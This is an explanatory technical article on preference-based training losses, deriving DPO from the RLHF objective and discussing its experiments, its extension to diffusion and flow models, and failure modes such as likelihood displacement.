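# Preference losses for generative models: DPO, SimPO and their use on images and 3D objects

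## Preference pairs and the probabilities that generators assign

Generative models are neural networks that produce new text, images or 3D objects after training on large collections of examples. This training teaches a model to imitate good and bad examples alike, so developers usually add a later round that uses judgements of quality to steer the output. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), from 2023, and its 2024 variant SimPO are loss functions for this later round, meaning that they define the number that training reduces. Both use pairs of outputs, one judged better than the other, and raise the probability of the better output relative to the worse one. Researchers devised them for language models and have since tried to apply the idea to image generators and several kinds of 3D generator. How well it works there depends largely on what can be computed about the probability a given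 generator assigns to its own outputs.

### What a preference pair contains

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$ and two outputs for it, one of which a judge has marked as better. The better output is the winner, $y_w$, and the other is the loser, $y_l$. In the recipe from *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the model itself writes both answers and human labellers choose between them. The outputs can also come from elsewhere. *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (Liu, Shao and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes on-policy outputs, which the current model produces, from off-policy outputs, which come from older or outside models. Off-policy outputs are quicker to obtain because somebody has often collected them already, but they may show faults that the current model never produces.

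Either a person or software can judge which output in a pair is better. Human labelling costs money, and Liu and colleagues describe the growing use of strong language models such as GPT-4 as annotators. Another option is a reward model, a separate network trained to score outputs as people would. It scores both outputs, and the one with the higher score becomes the preferred output. For some outputs an automatic test is enough, such as a program that counts the holes in a 3D surface. Such a test is consistent, but it detects only the faults it was programmed to find. When several people judge the same pair, the label can be a fraction, so seven votes out of ten become 0.7 instead of 1.

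Developers could instead ask judges for scores, say from 1 to 10. Judges don't need a scale to compare two outputs, but to score them, each judge has to use a scale consistently, and one might give a 7 to an output that another gives a 5. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested both methods in seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid jobs. Each experiment had 100 workers, and the team randomly assigned each worker to enter numbers or choose within pairs. The team then converted the numbers into choices by ordering them, so it could count errors the same way for both groups.

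Choosing gave fewer errors and took less time in all seven tasks. Error rates differed widely for distances between cities (17% against 46%) but only slightly for the quality of advertising taglines (29% against 31%). Taglines have no right answer, so "error" there means disagreement between workers. Workers took a median of 144 seconds to say which text had more spelling mistakes, compared with 525 seconds to count them.

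Comparisons are faster than ratings, but each one gives less information. A rating from 0 to 100 can take about a hundred values, whereas a choice between two items is a single bit. Shah and colleagues found that comparisons still give better final estimates if the noise in each comparison is low enough. They recommend trying both methods on a few items with known answers before choosing one.

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent test that comes closer to the outputs of today's models. In it, 51 lawyers judged legal documents that a language model had written at three intended levels of quality. On some tasks the lawyers chose between two documents, and on others they graded single documents against a detailed list of criteria. The median time was 1.92 minutes for a choice and 4.73 minutes for a grading. Choices matched the intended order 66.9% of the time and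 gradings 54.2%, with ties counted as half.

That accuracy gap overstates the advantage of choices over gradings, because the better documents were also longer. The team regenerated the weaker documents to reverse which one in each pair was longer, and lawyers who returned for a second round judged 300 of these altered pairs. The team estimates that about 66% of the choices' advantage over chance was associated with length, assuming that length helps when the better document is longer as much as it hurts when the weaker one is. Without that share, choices would match the intended order roughly 56% of the time, hardly more than the gradings did (and the gradings may have a length effect of their own). Yang and colleagues point out that length may be linked to quality in legal work, and that choices may be quick partly because picking the longer text is quick. Preference pairs used for training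 contain any habit the judges have, and the loss cannot separate that habit from quality.

### The Bradley-Terry model

A pile of choices has to become something a network can learn from. The usual bridge is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every output has a hidden score $r$, and that the chance of one output winning depends on the difference between the two scores:

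$$P(y_a \text{ beats } y_b \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_a}}{e^{r_a}+e^{r_b}} = \sigma(r_a - r_b), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If output A scores 3 and output B scores 2, the gap is 1, so the chance that a judge prefers A is $1/(1+e^{-1}) = 1/1.368$, or 73%. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The lawyers' 66.9% corresponds to a gap of only about 0.7.

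Scores of 103 and 102 would give the same 73%, because the formula depends only on the difference between them. Preference data therefore can't determine the absolute level of a score, and DPO makes use of this.

The formula also assumes a single scale of quality. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, each gap is about 1, so the gap between A and C is about 2 and A must beat C 88% of the time. Real judges can break this rule. One judge may care about accuracy and another about style, and a group with mixed priorities can even prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Most preference losses accept the simplification because it turns each labelled pair into an ordinary yes-or-no prediction problem.

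### The older route: a reward model, then reinforcement learning

Before DPO, developers mostly used preference pairs in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to give those answers a higher probability. The fine-tuned model then produces the outputs for the preference pairs.

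The next step fits a reward model to the pairs. Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, describe the common design, a language model with one extra layer that turns its internal representation of the whole text into a single number. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the Bradley-Terry probability that the winner wins:

$$L_{\text{reward}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

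When the reward model scores the winner 1 point higher than the loser, the loss is $-\log 0.73 = 0.31$. When it scores the loser 1 point higher, the loss is $-\log 0.27 = 1.31$. The gradient of the loss with respect to the score gap is also larger in magnitude in the second case (0.73 against 0.27), so the pairs that the reward model still ranks in the wrong order influence training the most.

Reinforcement learning then adjusts the generator. The generator writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Ordinary gradient training cannot do this directly, since text consists of discrete choices and no gradient runs from the score back through them. The objective has two parts:

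$$\max_{\pi_\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. The first part is the average reward of the model's own answers. The second is a penalty, weighted by $\beta$ (beta), for moving away from the reference model.

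Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. One can estimate it here by sampling many answers from the trained model, dividing each answer's probability under that model by its probability under the reference model, and averaging the logarithms of these ratios. The divergence is zero if the two models assign the same probability to every answer and positive otherwise.

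In a simple example, a prompt has only two possible answers, a good one with reward 1 and a bad one with reward 0. The reference model gives each a probability of 50%. A trained model that gives the good answer a probability of 90% has an average reward of 0.90 and a KL divergence from the reference model of $0.9 \log 1.8 + 0.1 \log 0.2 = 0.37$. A model that gives it 73% has an average reward of 0.73 and a divergence of 0.11. Each model's score is its average reward minus $\beta$ times its divergence. With $\beta = 1$, the 73% model scores higher, at 0.62 against 0.53. With $\beta = 0.1$, the 90% model scores higher, at 0.86 against 0.72.

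Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is reliable only for outputs similar to its training data, so a generator whose outputs drift away from that data may produce poor answers that score well. The penalty also keeps answers varied, because without it the generator could end up producing only a few high-scoring ones.

The procedure works, but Xiao and Zhu count four networks in it: the generator, the reference model, the reward model, and a value model that predicts how much reward is still to come. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025) add in *The Principles of Diffusion Models* that every update needs freshly generated samples and that the reinforcement-learning stage is unstable. DPO avoids most of this by starting from the exact solution of the objective above. It still compares $\pi_\theta$ with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which requires the probability that each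 assigns to a complete output.

### Exact probabilities from token-by-token models

A language model writes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities sum to one. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. Products of many small numbers are awkward, so practitioners take logarithms and add:

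$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Suppose the trained model gives the three tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25. The answer's probability is their product, 0.1. The logarithms of the three probabilities are −0.69, −0.22 and −1.39, and they add up to −2.30, the logarithm of 0.1. If the reference model gives the same tokens 0.4, 0.8 and 0.2, the product is 0.064 and the log-probability is −2.75. The difference of 0.45 means that training has made this answer about 1.56 times as probable. The KL penalty of the previous section is the average of such differences over the trained model's own answers.

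Supervised fine-tuning raises this same sum of token log-probabilities for every example answer. The sum can be calculated exactly, and one pass of the network over the finished answer gives all the token probabilities. The same holds for any generator that works in tokens, including those that write a 3D mesh as a sequence of coordinates.

Length strongly affects the total log-probability. An answer of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a log-probability of −10.5, far below the −2.30 of the three-token answer, although the model assigned each of its tokens a higher probability. SimPO deals with this by averaging the log-probability over tokens.

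### Errors in place of probabilities: diffusion and flow models

Most image generators do not work in tokens. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps until an image remains. To train one, developers run the process in the other direction. They take a real image $x_0$, pick a noise level $t$ at random, draw random noise $\epsilon$, and mix the two:

$$x_t = \alpha_t x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t^2}\;\epsilon$$

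The number $\alpha_t$ is the share of the image that survives. The network sees the mixture, the noise level and usually a prompt, and predicts the noise. The loss is the average squared error of that prediction, which this account calls the denoising error:

$$L_{\text{diffusion}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_0,\,t,\,\epsilon}\,\big\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t) - \epsilon\big\|^2$$

For a single pixel with a value of 0.5, noise of 1 and $\alpha_t = 0.8$, the mixture is $0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0$. If the network predicts a noise of 0.7, the squared error is 0.09.

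This loss contains no probabilities. A diffusion model does assign each image a probability, but its exact value is a sum over the countless noisy paths that could end in that image. A bound on it takes less computation. Lai and colleagues show that the negative log-probability of an image is at most a weighted sum of denoising errors over all noise levels, plus a term for the final cleaning step and a term that a sensible noise schedule makes negligible. Low denoising errors therefore guarantee a minimum log-probability. Training approximates this weighted sum using a few random noise levels, and the common loss above leaves out the weights.

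Flow models learn a velocity field, which gives the direction and speed in which each point should move to get from noise to data. In the common kind, rectified flow, the training path is a straight line between an image and a sample of noise, $x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon$, with $t$ running from 0 (image) to 1 (noise). The velocity along that line is $\epsilon - x_0$, and the network learns to predict it:

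$$L_{\text{flow}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_0,\,t,\,\epsilon}\,\big\|v_\theta(x_t, t) - (\epsilon - x_0)\big\|^2$$

Generation follows the velocity field backwards, from noise to image. With the same pixel and the same noise at $t = 0.5$, the mixture is 0.75 and the true velocity is 0.5, so a prediction of 0.2 again gives an error of 0.09. The two losses are closely related because the network receives $x_t$ as input, so any velocity prediction also determines a noise prediction. On this straight path, the velocity error equals the noise error divided by $(1-t)^2$. Methods for diffusion models can therefore often move to flow models with small changes.

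A slower method can compute a log-probability for both kinds of generator. It treats generation as a differential equation, solves it from the image back to the noise, and tracks how the equation's field squeezes or stretches the space around the path. Lai and colleagues judge that this takes too much computation for preference training, and add that gradients passed back through the whole trajectory can vanish or explode.

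DPO needs four log-probabilities for every pair: those of the winner and the loser, each under the trained model and the reference model. A language model computes each one exactly in a single pass. A diffusion or flow model would have to solve an equation for each one at every training step, which makes it hard to apply DPO directly to images and 3D objects. Methods for images and 3D therefore use denoising or velocity errors instead. These errors give only a lower bound on the log-probability, so they can rank a pair wrongly even with better sampling. For example, if the lower bound is −100 for the winner and −105 for the loser, the loser may still be more probable, because its true log-probability could be −90 while the winner's is −100.

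## The DPO loss, derived step by step

The RLHF objective has an exact solution, which lets us write the reward in terms of the generator's probabilities. Rafailov and colleagues used this to turn the reward-model loss into a loss for the generator itself.

### The best model for a given reward

Take one prompt $x$ and suppose that the reward $r(x,y)$ of every possible answer is known. The KL divergence is an average over the model's own answers, just as the expected reward is, so the RLHF objective fits into a single average:

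$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Dividing by $-\beta$ turns this into a minimisation. Since $r/\beta$ is the logarithm of $e^{r/\beta}$, it can move inside the fraction:

$$\min_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}\right], \qquad q(y \mid x) = e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

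This would be a KL divergence if $q$ were a probability distribution. It usually isn't one, because its values over all possible answers need not add up to 1. Their sum is the normalising constant:

$$Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Dividing $q$ by $Z(x)$ gives a proper distribution, $\pi^*$, and the quantity to minimise becomes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$. The first is never negative, and it is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. The best model is therefore

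$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best model multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor that grows with the answer's reward, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. A smaller $\beta$ makes these factors more extreme.

In the earlier two-answer example, the good answer had reward 1, the bad one had reward 0, and the reference model gave each a probability of 50%. With $\beta = 1$, the factors are 2.72 and 1, the products are 1.36 and 0.5, and $Z$ is 1.86. The good answer gets a probability of $1.36 / 1.86$, or 73%, so the 73% model in that example was the best possible one for $\beta = 1$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the good answer's factor is about 22,000, and the best model gives it a probability of 99.995%.

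Researchers knew this formula before DPO, but $Z$ made it hard to use. $Z$ is a sum over every possible answer, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{94}$ answers of 20 tokens alone.

### The constant that cancels

The formula also works in the other direction. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

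For the two-answer prompt with $\beta = 1$, the good answer's reward is $\log(0.731/0.5) + \log 1.86 = 0.38 + 0.62 = 1$. The bad answer's reward is $-0.62 + 0.62 = 0$. The formula recovers both rewards from the probabilities, but it still contains $Z$.

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both outputs in a preference pair belong to the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for both and disappears from the difference. (Outputs for two different prompts would have different constants, and those would not cancel.) What remains is a preference probability made entirely of quantities that a language model can compute:

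$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l \mid x) = \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Nobody has $\pi^*$, the best model for the judges' true reward. DPO puts the trainable model $\pi_\theta$ in its place and adjusts it until the formula predicts the judges' choices well. As in reward-model training, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the winner wins, averaged over the dataset:

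$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ is the implicit reward. Training fits this reward to the pairs, and $\pi_\theta$ is already the optimal generator for it, so no second stage is necessary. Rafailov and colleagues derive a similar loss for judges who rank several answers instead of choosing between two. The constant cancels there too, because all the answers share a prompt.

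### What the theorem on equivalent rewards guarantees

The implicit reward leaves out $\beta \log Z(x)$, which depends only on the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues call two rewards equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt, and they prove that equivalent rewards predict the same preferences and have the same optimal model. The implicit reward can therefore stand in for the full reward that includes the term.

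The DPO paper's main theorem assumes that $\beta$ is positive and that the reference model gives every answer a probability above zero. Every family of equivalent rewards then contains exactly one reward of the form $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for some distribution $\pi$, and it is the one for which $Z$ equals 1. In the two-answer example, its values are 0.38 and −0.62, which are the original rewards of 1 and 0 shifted down by 0.62. A reward written as a log-ratio can therefore represent any preferences that a Bradley-Terry reward could produce.

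The theorem is about whether a suitable distribution $\pi$ exists, but a network with a fixed number of parameters may be unable to represent that distribution. The result of training can then depend on which pairs the judges happened to compare. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives a small example. Three answers have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The model has a single parameter $\theta$, and its probabilities for the three answers are proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. The reference model has $\theta = 0$ and gives each answer a probability of one third. Any change to $\theta$ that raises the first answer above the third also pushes the second answer, which is the best, below the third.

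If nearly all the pairs compare the first answer with the third, the loss is lowest when their implicit rewards differ by about 1, which means $\theta = 1/\beta$. With $\beta = 10$, the probabilities become 37%, 30% and 33%, so the best answer is the least likely and the average reward falls from 2.00 to 1.97. If most pairs compare the first two answers, $\theta$ moves the other way and the average reward rises. Gopalan and colleagues assume unlimited data and perfect optimisation, so neither a larger dataset nor longer training would help. RLHF with an accurate reward model would raise the average reward, because it would take all three rewards into account.

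*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares DPO and RLHF more generally. With unlimited data, both reach the same optimum if the generator and the reward model can represent their targets. If only the generator is too limited, RLHF does at least as well as DPO and sometimes better. If only the reward model is too limited, DPO has the advantage. The team found the same pattern in small experiments with GPT-2-large, a 774-million-parameter language model. Freezing half of the generator's layers favoured RLHF, while training only the last part of the reward model favoured a version of DPO that keeps sampling new pairs.

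DPO can also need more preference pairs than a separate reward model. A reward model gives one score to a finished answer, whereas DPO has to express the same preference through the probability of each token. The right probability for an early token depends on everything the reference model might write after it, so DPO's target can be complicated even when the reward is simple. Shi and colleagues prove this for a constructed two-token task in which only a few features affect the reward. They also trained GPT-2-large on 1,000 to 9,000 pairs, and the separate reward model outperformed DPO's implicit reward when pairs were scarce.

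The theorem also does not guarantee that the winner ends up more probable than the loser. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the loser can remain more probable under the optimal model if its lead under the reference model is large enough. Suppose the reference model makes the loser 100 times as probable as the winner, a difference of 4.6 in log-probability. If the true reward gap is 0.4 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the optimal model reduces that difference by $0.4/0.1 = 4$, to 0.6, so the loser is still about 1.8 times as probable as the winner.

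Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and RLHF share an objective only if the reference model is good enough to prevent this. That seems too strong. $Z$ cancels whichever output is more probable, and with ample data and a flexible model, the DPO loss reaches its minimum at the same distribution as RLHF. The example shows a limit of both methods, because their shared objective penalises distance from the reference model even where that model is wrong.

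### One pair in numbers

In this illustrative example, the winner is a 40-token answer and the loser a 20-token answer to the same prompt, with $\beta = 0.1$.

| | Tokens | Log-probability now | Log-probability under the reference model | Change | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner | 40 | −60 | −64 | +4 | 0.4 |
| Loser | 20 | −26 | −25 | −1 | −0.1 |

The gap between the rewards is 0.5, so the implied chance that a judge prefers the winner is $\sigma(0.5)$, or 62%, and the loss is $-\log 0.622 = 0.474$. At the start of training the model is identical to its reference copy, so for every pair in the dataset both rewards are 0, the implied chance is 50% and the loss is 0.693.

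The loss depends on how far each log-probability has moved, and the starting levels cancel out. The loser's log-probability is still 34 higher than the winner's, partly because it has half as many tokens, but this does not affect the result. (SimPO compares averages per token, so the same pair looks different there.)

The example also shows how $\beta$ controls the distance from the reference model. Suppose many judges compare this pair and 73% choose the winner. The loss averaged over their labels is lowest when the reward gap is 1. To reach that gap, the winner's log-ratio has to exceed the loser's by 10 when $\beta = 0.1$, but only by 2 when $\beta = 0.5$, so the larger $\beta$ lets the model match the judges while staying much closer to the reference model. $\beta$ therefore has the effect of the KL penalty, even though DPO never calculates that penalty during training. If a pair has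 only one label, as most do, the loss has no such minimum and keeps falling as the gap grows, which contributes to some of the failures covered in the next section.

### The gradient and its three factors

Training changes the model's parameters in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, which is the opposite of the gradient. Let $u$ be the reward gap between winner and loser. The derivative of $-\log \sigma(u)$ with respect to $u$ is $-\sigma(-u)$. The reference model is frozen, so its log-probabilities are constants and drop out when one differentiates $u$ with respect to the parameters. This leaves

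$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\,\beta \cdot \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big) \cdot \big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The first factor, $\beta$, scales the gradient of every pair equally. The last factor sets the direction, so a step against the gradient raises the winner's log-probability relative to the loser's. The winner's own probability can still fall, and the next section covers cases in which it does.

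The factor between them is a weight from 0 to 1 that measures how wrong the current ranking is. It starts at 0.5 for every pair. In the example above it has dropped to $\sigma(-0.5) = 0.38$, because the model now ranks the pair correctly by a small margin. The weight would be 0.95 if the loser's reward were 3 points higher than the winner's, and 0.05 if it were 3 points lower, in which case the pair would have almost no further influence. Reward-model training gives badly ranked pairs more influence in the same way.

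Rafailov and colleagues report that language models can degenerate without this weight. They tested unlikelihood training, a simpler method that raises the winner's log-probability and lowers the loser's, with an optional coefficient to soften the second part. When asked to summarise Reddit posts, a model trained this way wrote a few words and then repeated "when" over and over. They attribute this to training that lowers the losers' probability without limit. A log-probability has no lower limit, so the loss can keep falling long after the model ranks a pair correctly, and this continued training damages other text. In DPO, the weight shrinks towards zero on such pairs.

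The paper prints two of these failed summaries but doesn't report how often such failures occur. The comparison also removes the reference model along with the weight, because the reference model enters DPO's gradient only through the weight.

### From sampling to training

The whole procedure has six steps:

1. Fine-tune a model on good examples of the task.
2. For each prompt, sample two or more outputs from this model.
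3. Have people or software mark the better output in each pair.
4. Make a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model as the reference model, and choose $\beta$.
5. Calculate the reference model's log-probability for every winner and loser.
6. Take the pairs in small batches, calculate the trained model's log-probabilities for both outputs, and update its parameters using the gradient of the DPO loss.

Training needs no new samples after the second step. The reference model's values never change, so developers can calculate and store them once, then keep only the model being trained in memory. In *Lecture 6* of his RLHF course, Lambert estimates that this cuts peak memory use by about half. The loss takes only a few lines of code.

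Developers who reuse public preference data may not have the model that generated the outputs, and their own reference model may assign those outputs low probability. Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning on the preferred outputs and using the resulting model as the reference. This brings the reference closer to the model that generated the data.

The DPO paper's default settings were a $\beta$ of 0.1, batches of 64 pairs and a learning rate that rose gradually to $10^{-6}$ over the first 150 steps. For summarisation, it used a $\beta$ of 0.5. Other groups needed some time to find settings that worked, and Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, particularly notes the surprisingly low learning rates required. He dates the first widely noticed successes, including the chat models Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2, to the autumn of 2023, several months after the DPO paper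 came out in May.

### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks with models of up to 6 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. They mainly compared it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF.

In the first task, a model received the opening 2 to 8 tokens of a film review and had to continue it with positive sentiment. The team fine-tuned GPT-2-large on film reviews, sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and formed all six pairs from each set of four. An existing sentiment classifier chose the winner of each pair. The same classifier scored the trained models' continuations, so the team knew the true reward and could plot it against the KL divergence from the reference model. Across 22 training runs with different methods and settings, DPO achieved the highest reward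 at every level of divergence.

Shi and colleagues attribute this result to a weak reward model, built from GPT-2-large and trained for only three passes over the data. That can't be the whole explanation, because DPO also beat a version of PPO that used the classifier's own scores. PPO's difficulty in optimising even a perfect reward must have contributed. Since one classifier supplied both the labels and the scores, the task tested how well each method optimises a given reward, not whether people would like the results.

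For the second task, summarising Reddit posts, the team used human preferences that other researchers had collected on the outputs of a similar model. They trained GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and asked GPT-4 to compare its summaries with ones written by people. The results depended on the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are. At temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable token, DPO won about 61% of comparisons and PPO won 57%. PPO's win rate was highest at that temperature and fell to the level of the untrained GPT-J at high temperatures, while DPO's varied much less. Fine-tuning on the preferred summaries alone did not significantly improve on the starting model.

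The DPO paper also reports tests of both models on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, a kind of text neither was trained on. DPO kept its lead over PPO, though both lost most comparisons against the summaries supplied with the articles. DPO won 36% and PPO 26% at temperature 0, and DPO won 31% and PPO 23% at temperature 0.25.

To test how well GPT-4 worked as a judge, the team recruited 25 volunteers, mostly Stanford students in technical subjects, to compare Reddit summaries from different methods with those PPO produced at temperature 0. GPT-4 judged the same comparisons under two instructions. One asked only which summary covered the important points better, and the other also asked for conciseness.

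| Method compared with PPO at temperature 0 | Wins according to GPT-4, simple instruction | Wins according to GPT-4, concise instruction | Wins according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, temperature 0.25 | 47% | 54% | 58% |
| Fine-tuned model, temperature 0.25 | 27% | 32% | 43% |
| PPO, temperature 1.0 | 13% | 12% | 17% |

On the DPO comparisons, GPT-4 with the concise instruction agreed with people 67% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other (65%). The main results use this instruction because, with the simple one, GPT-4 preferred longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. Under the simple instruction, DPO would have narrowly lost to PPO. Human judges favoured DPO, but the size of its lead is uncertain because the result comes from 272 judgements of about 150 pairs of summaries and has a standard error of 3 to 4 percentage points.

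The third task was to answer a single request from a user. The team used Anthropic's public dataset of 170,000 conversations, each ending in a preferred and a rejected answer. No fine-tuned starting model was available, so they first trained Pythia-2.8B, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, on the preferred answers and then applied DPO. They used GPT-4 to compare the new answers with the dataset's preferred ones. Of the methods that were practical to run, only DPO improved on the preferred answers. It did about as well as or better than a method far too slow for ordinary use, which was to sample 128 answers and keep the one that a reward model scored highest.

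This task had no good comparison with PPO. The team tried a publicly available PPO model trained on the same data, but could not find a prompt or temperature at which it beat the untrained Pythia model. They treated best-of-128 as a rough substitute for PPO. GPT-4 also made clear mistakes as a judge. When a user asked for 7 plus 2, the DPO model answered nine, then invented an "arithmetic-prefix method". GPT-4 preferred the dataset's answer of 11.

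These experiments showed that DPO could match or beat the PPO versions available in 2023 with far fewer resources, but they did not settle which method is better in general. Shi and colleagues point to later comparisons with Llama and Tülu 2 models in which RLHF with a good reward model outperformed DPO. Lambert considers DPO a way to get a solid model but not the best one, and he thinks most laboratories now have the engineering resources for methods with higher peak performance. Developers still used DPO in 2025, for example in the open models SmolLM 3 and Olmo 3. It has also led to many variants. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) sorts them by whether they change the preference data, the training set-up, the constraint that keeps the model near its reference copy, or properties of the trained model such as a bias towards long answers.

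## Known failures of DPO on language models, and the repairs

Because the DPO loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, it can fall while the winner becomes less probable. In the previous section's example, the winner's log-probability rose by 4 and the loser's fell by 1, giving a loss of 0.474. The loss would be the same if the winner's had fallen by 2 and the loser's by 7. If the winner's fell by 10 and the loser's by 30, the gap would be 2 and the loss 0.127, although the winner would be about 22,000 times less probable than before training.

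### A winner that loses probability

In practice, several groups have seen winners and losers both become less probable as the DPO loss falls. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that the loss approaches its minimum of zero as the loser's probability approaches zero, whatever probability the winner has.

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, describe three effects that begin with D (the title has nothing to do with geometry). They are a drastic drop in the loser's probability, degradation into merely suppressing losers, and dispersion of probability to outputs that appear in no pair. Their argument compares how sensitive the loss is to each of the two probabilities:

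$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{DPO}}}{\partial \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)} \Big/ \frac{\partial L_{\text{DPO}}}{\partial \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)} = -\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}$$

If the winner has a probability of 0.2 and the loser 0.01, the loss is 20 times as sensitive to a small change in the loser's probability as to the same change in the winner's. This ratio grows without limit as the loser's probability approaches zero.

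This imbalance arises largely because the gradients are measured in probabilities. Training changes a network's parameters, and a parameter change moves a small probability by a proportionally small amount, which cancels the ratio. In log-probabilities, the DPO gradient pushes the winner and the loser by equal amounts in opposite directions. Yan and colleagues also find gradients of similar size for single tokens. Something else must therefore make the winner's probability fall, and they suggest a plausible cause. The two outputs answer the same prompt and share many tokens, so changes that lower the loser's probability often lower the winner's too.

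They reproduced the pattern in a toy network with four prompts and ten possible responses. Four responses were winners, four were losers, and two appeared in no pair. Winners and losers all started with a probability of 0.12. The winners' average probability rose and then fell, while the two unpaired responses became more probable. The experiment exaggerates the effect, as the team acknowledges, because the toy network was trained on the same few pairs for 500 passes, whereas DPO on a real model usually takes about one.

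### Where the lost probability goes

When the winner's probability falls, other outputs must gain the probability it loses, because probabilities add up to one. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this fall likelihood displacement. It is benign if the probability moves to outputs as good as the winner, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

Their simplest experiment used statements that a model had to agree or disagree with in a single token. They fine-tuned three models on the preferred tokens, then applied DPO to one randomly chosen prompt. The probabilities below are averages over ten such DPO runs, each with a different prompt.

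| Model | Winner and loser | Winner's probability before DPO | After its largest drop | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.96 | 0.27 | Variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 | 0.01 | "Yes", a variant of "no" |
| Gemma-2B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 | 0.77 | Variants of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 | 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", variants of "no" |
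| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 | 0.03 | Variants of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 | 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", variants of "sure" |

The harm occurred when winner and loser had similar meanings. A language model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of the token's vector and a hidden vector that represents the text so far. A DPO step moves the hidden vector along the winner's token vector minus the loser's. If both token vectors contain a large component for "negative answer", the subtraction removes it, and the remainder can point towards a token with the opposite meaning.

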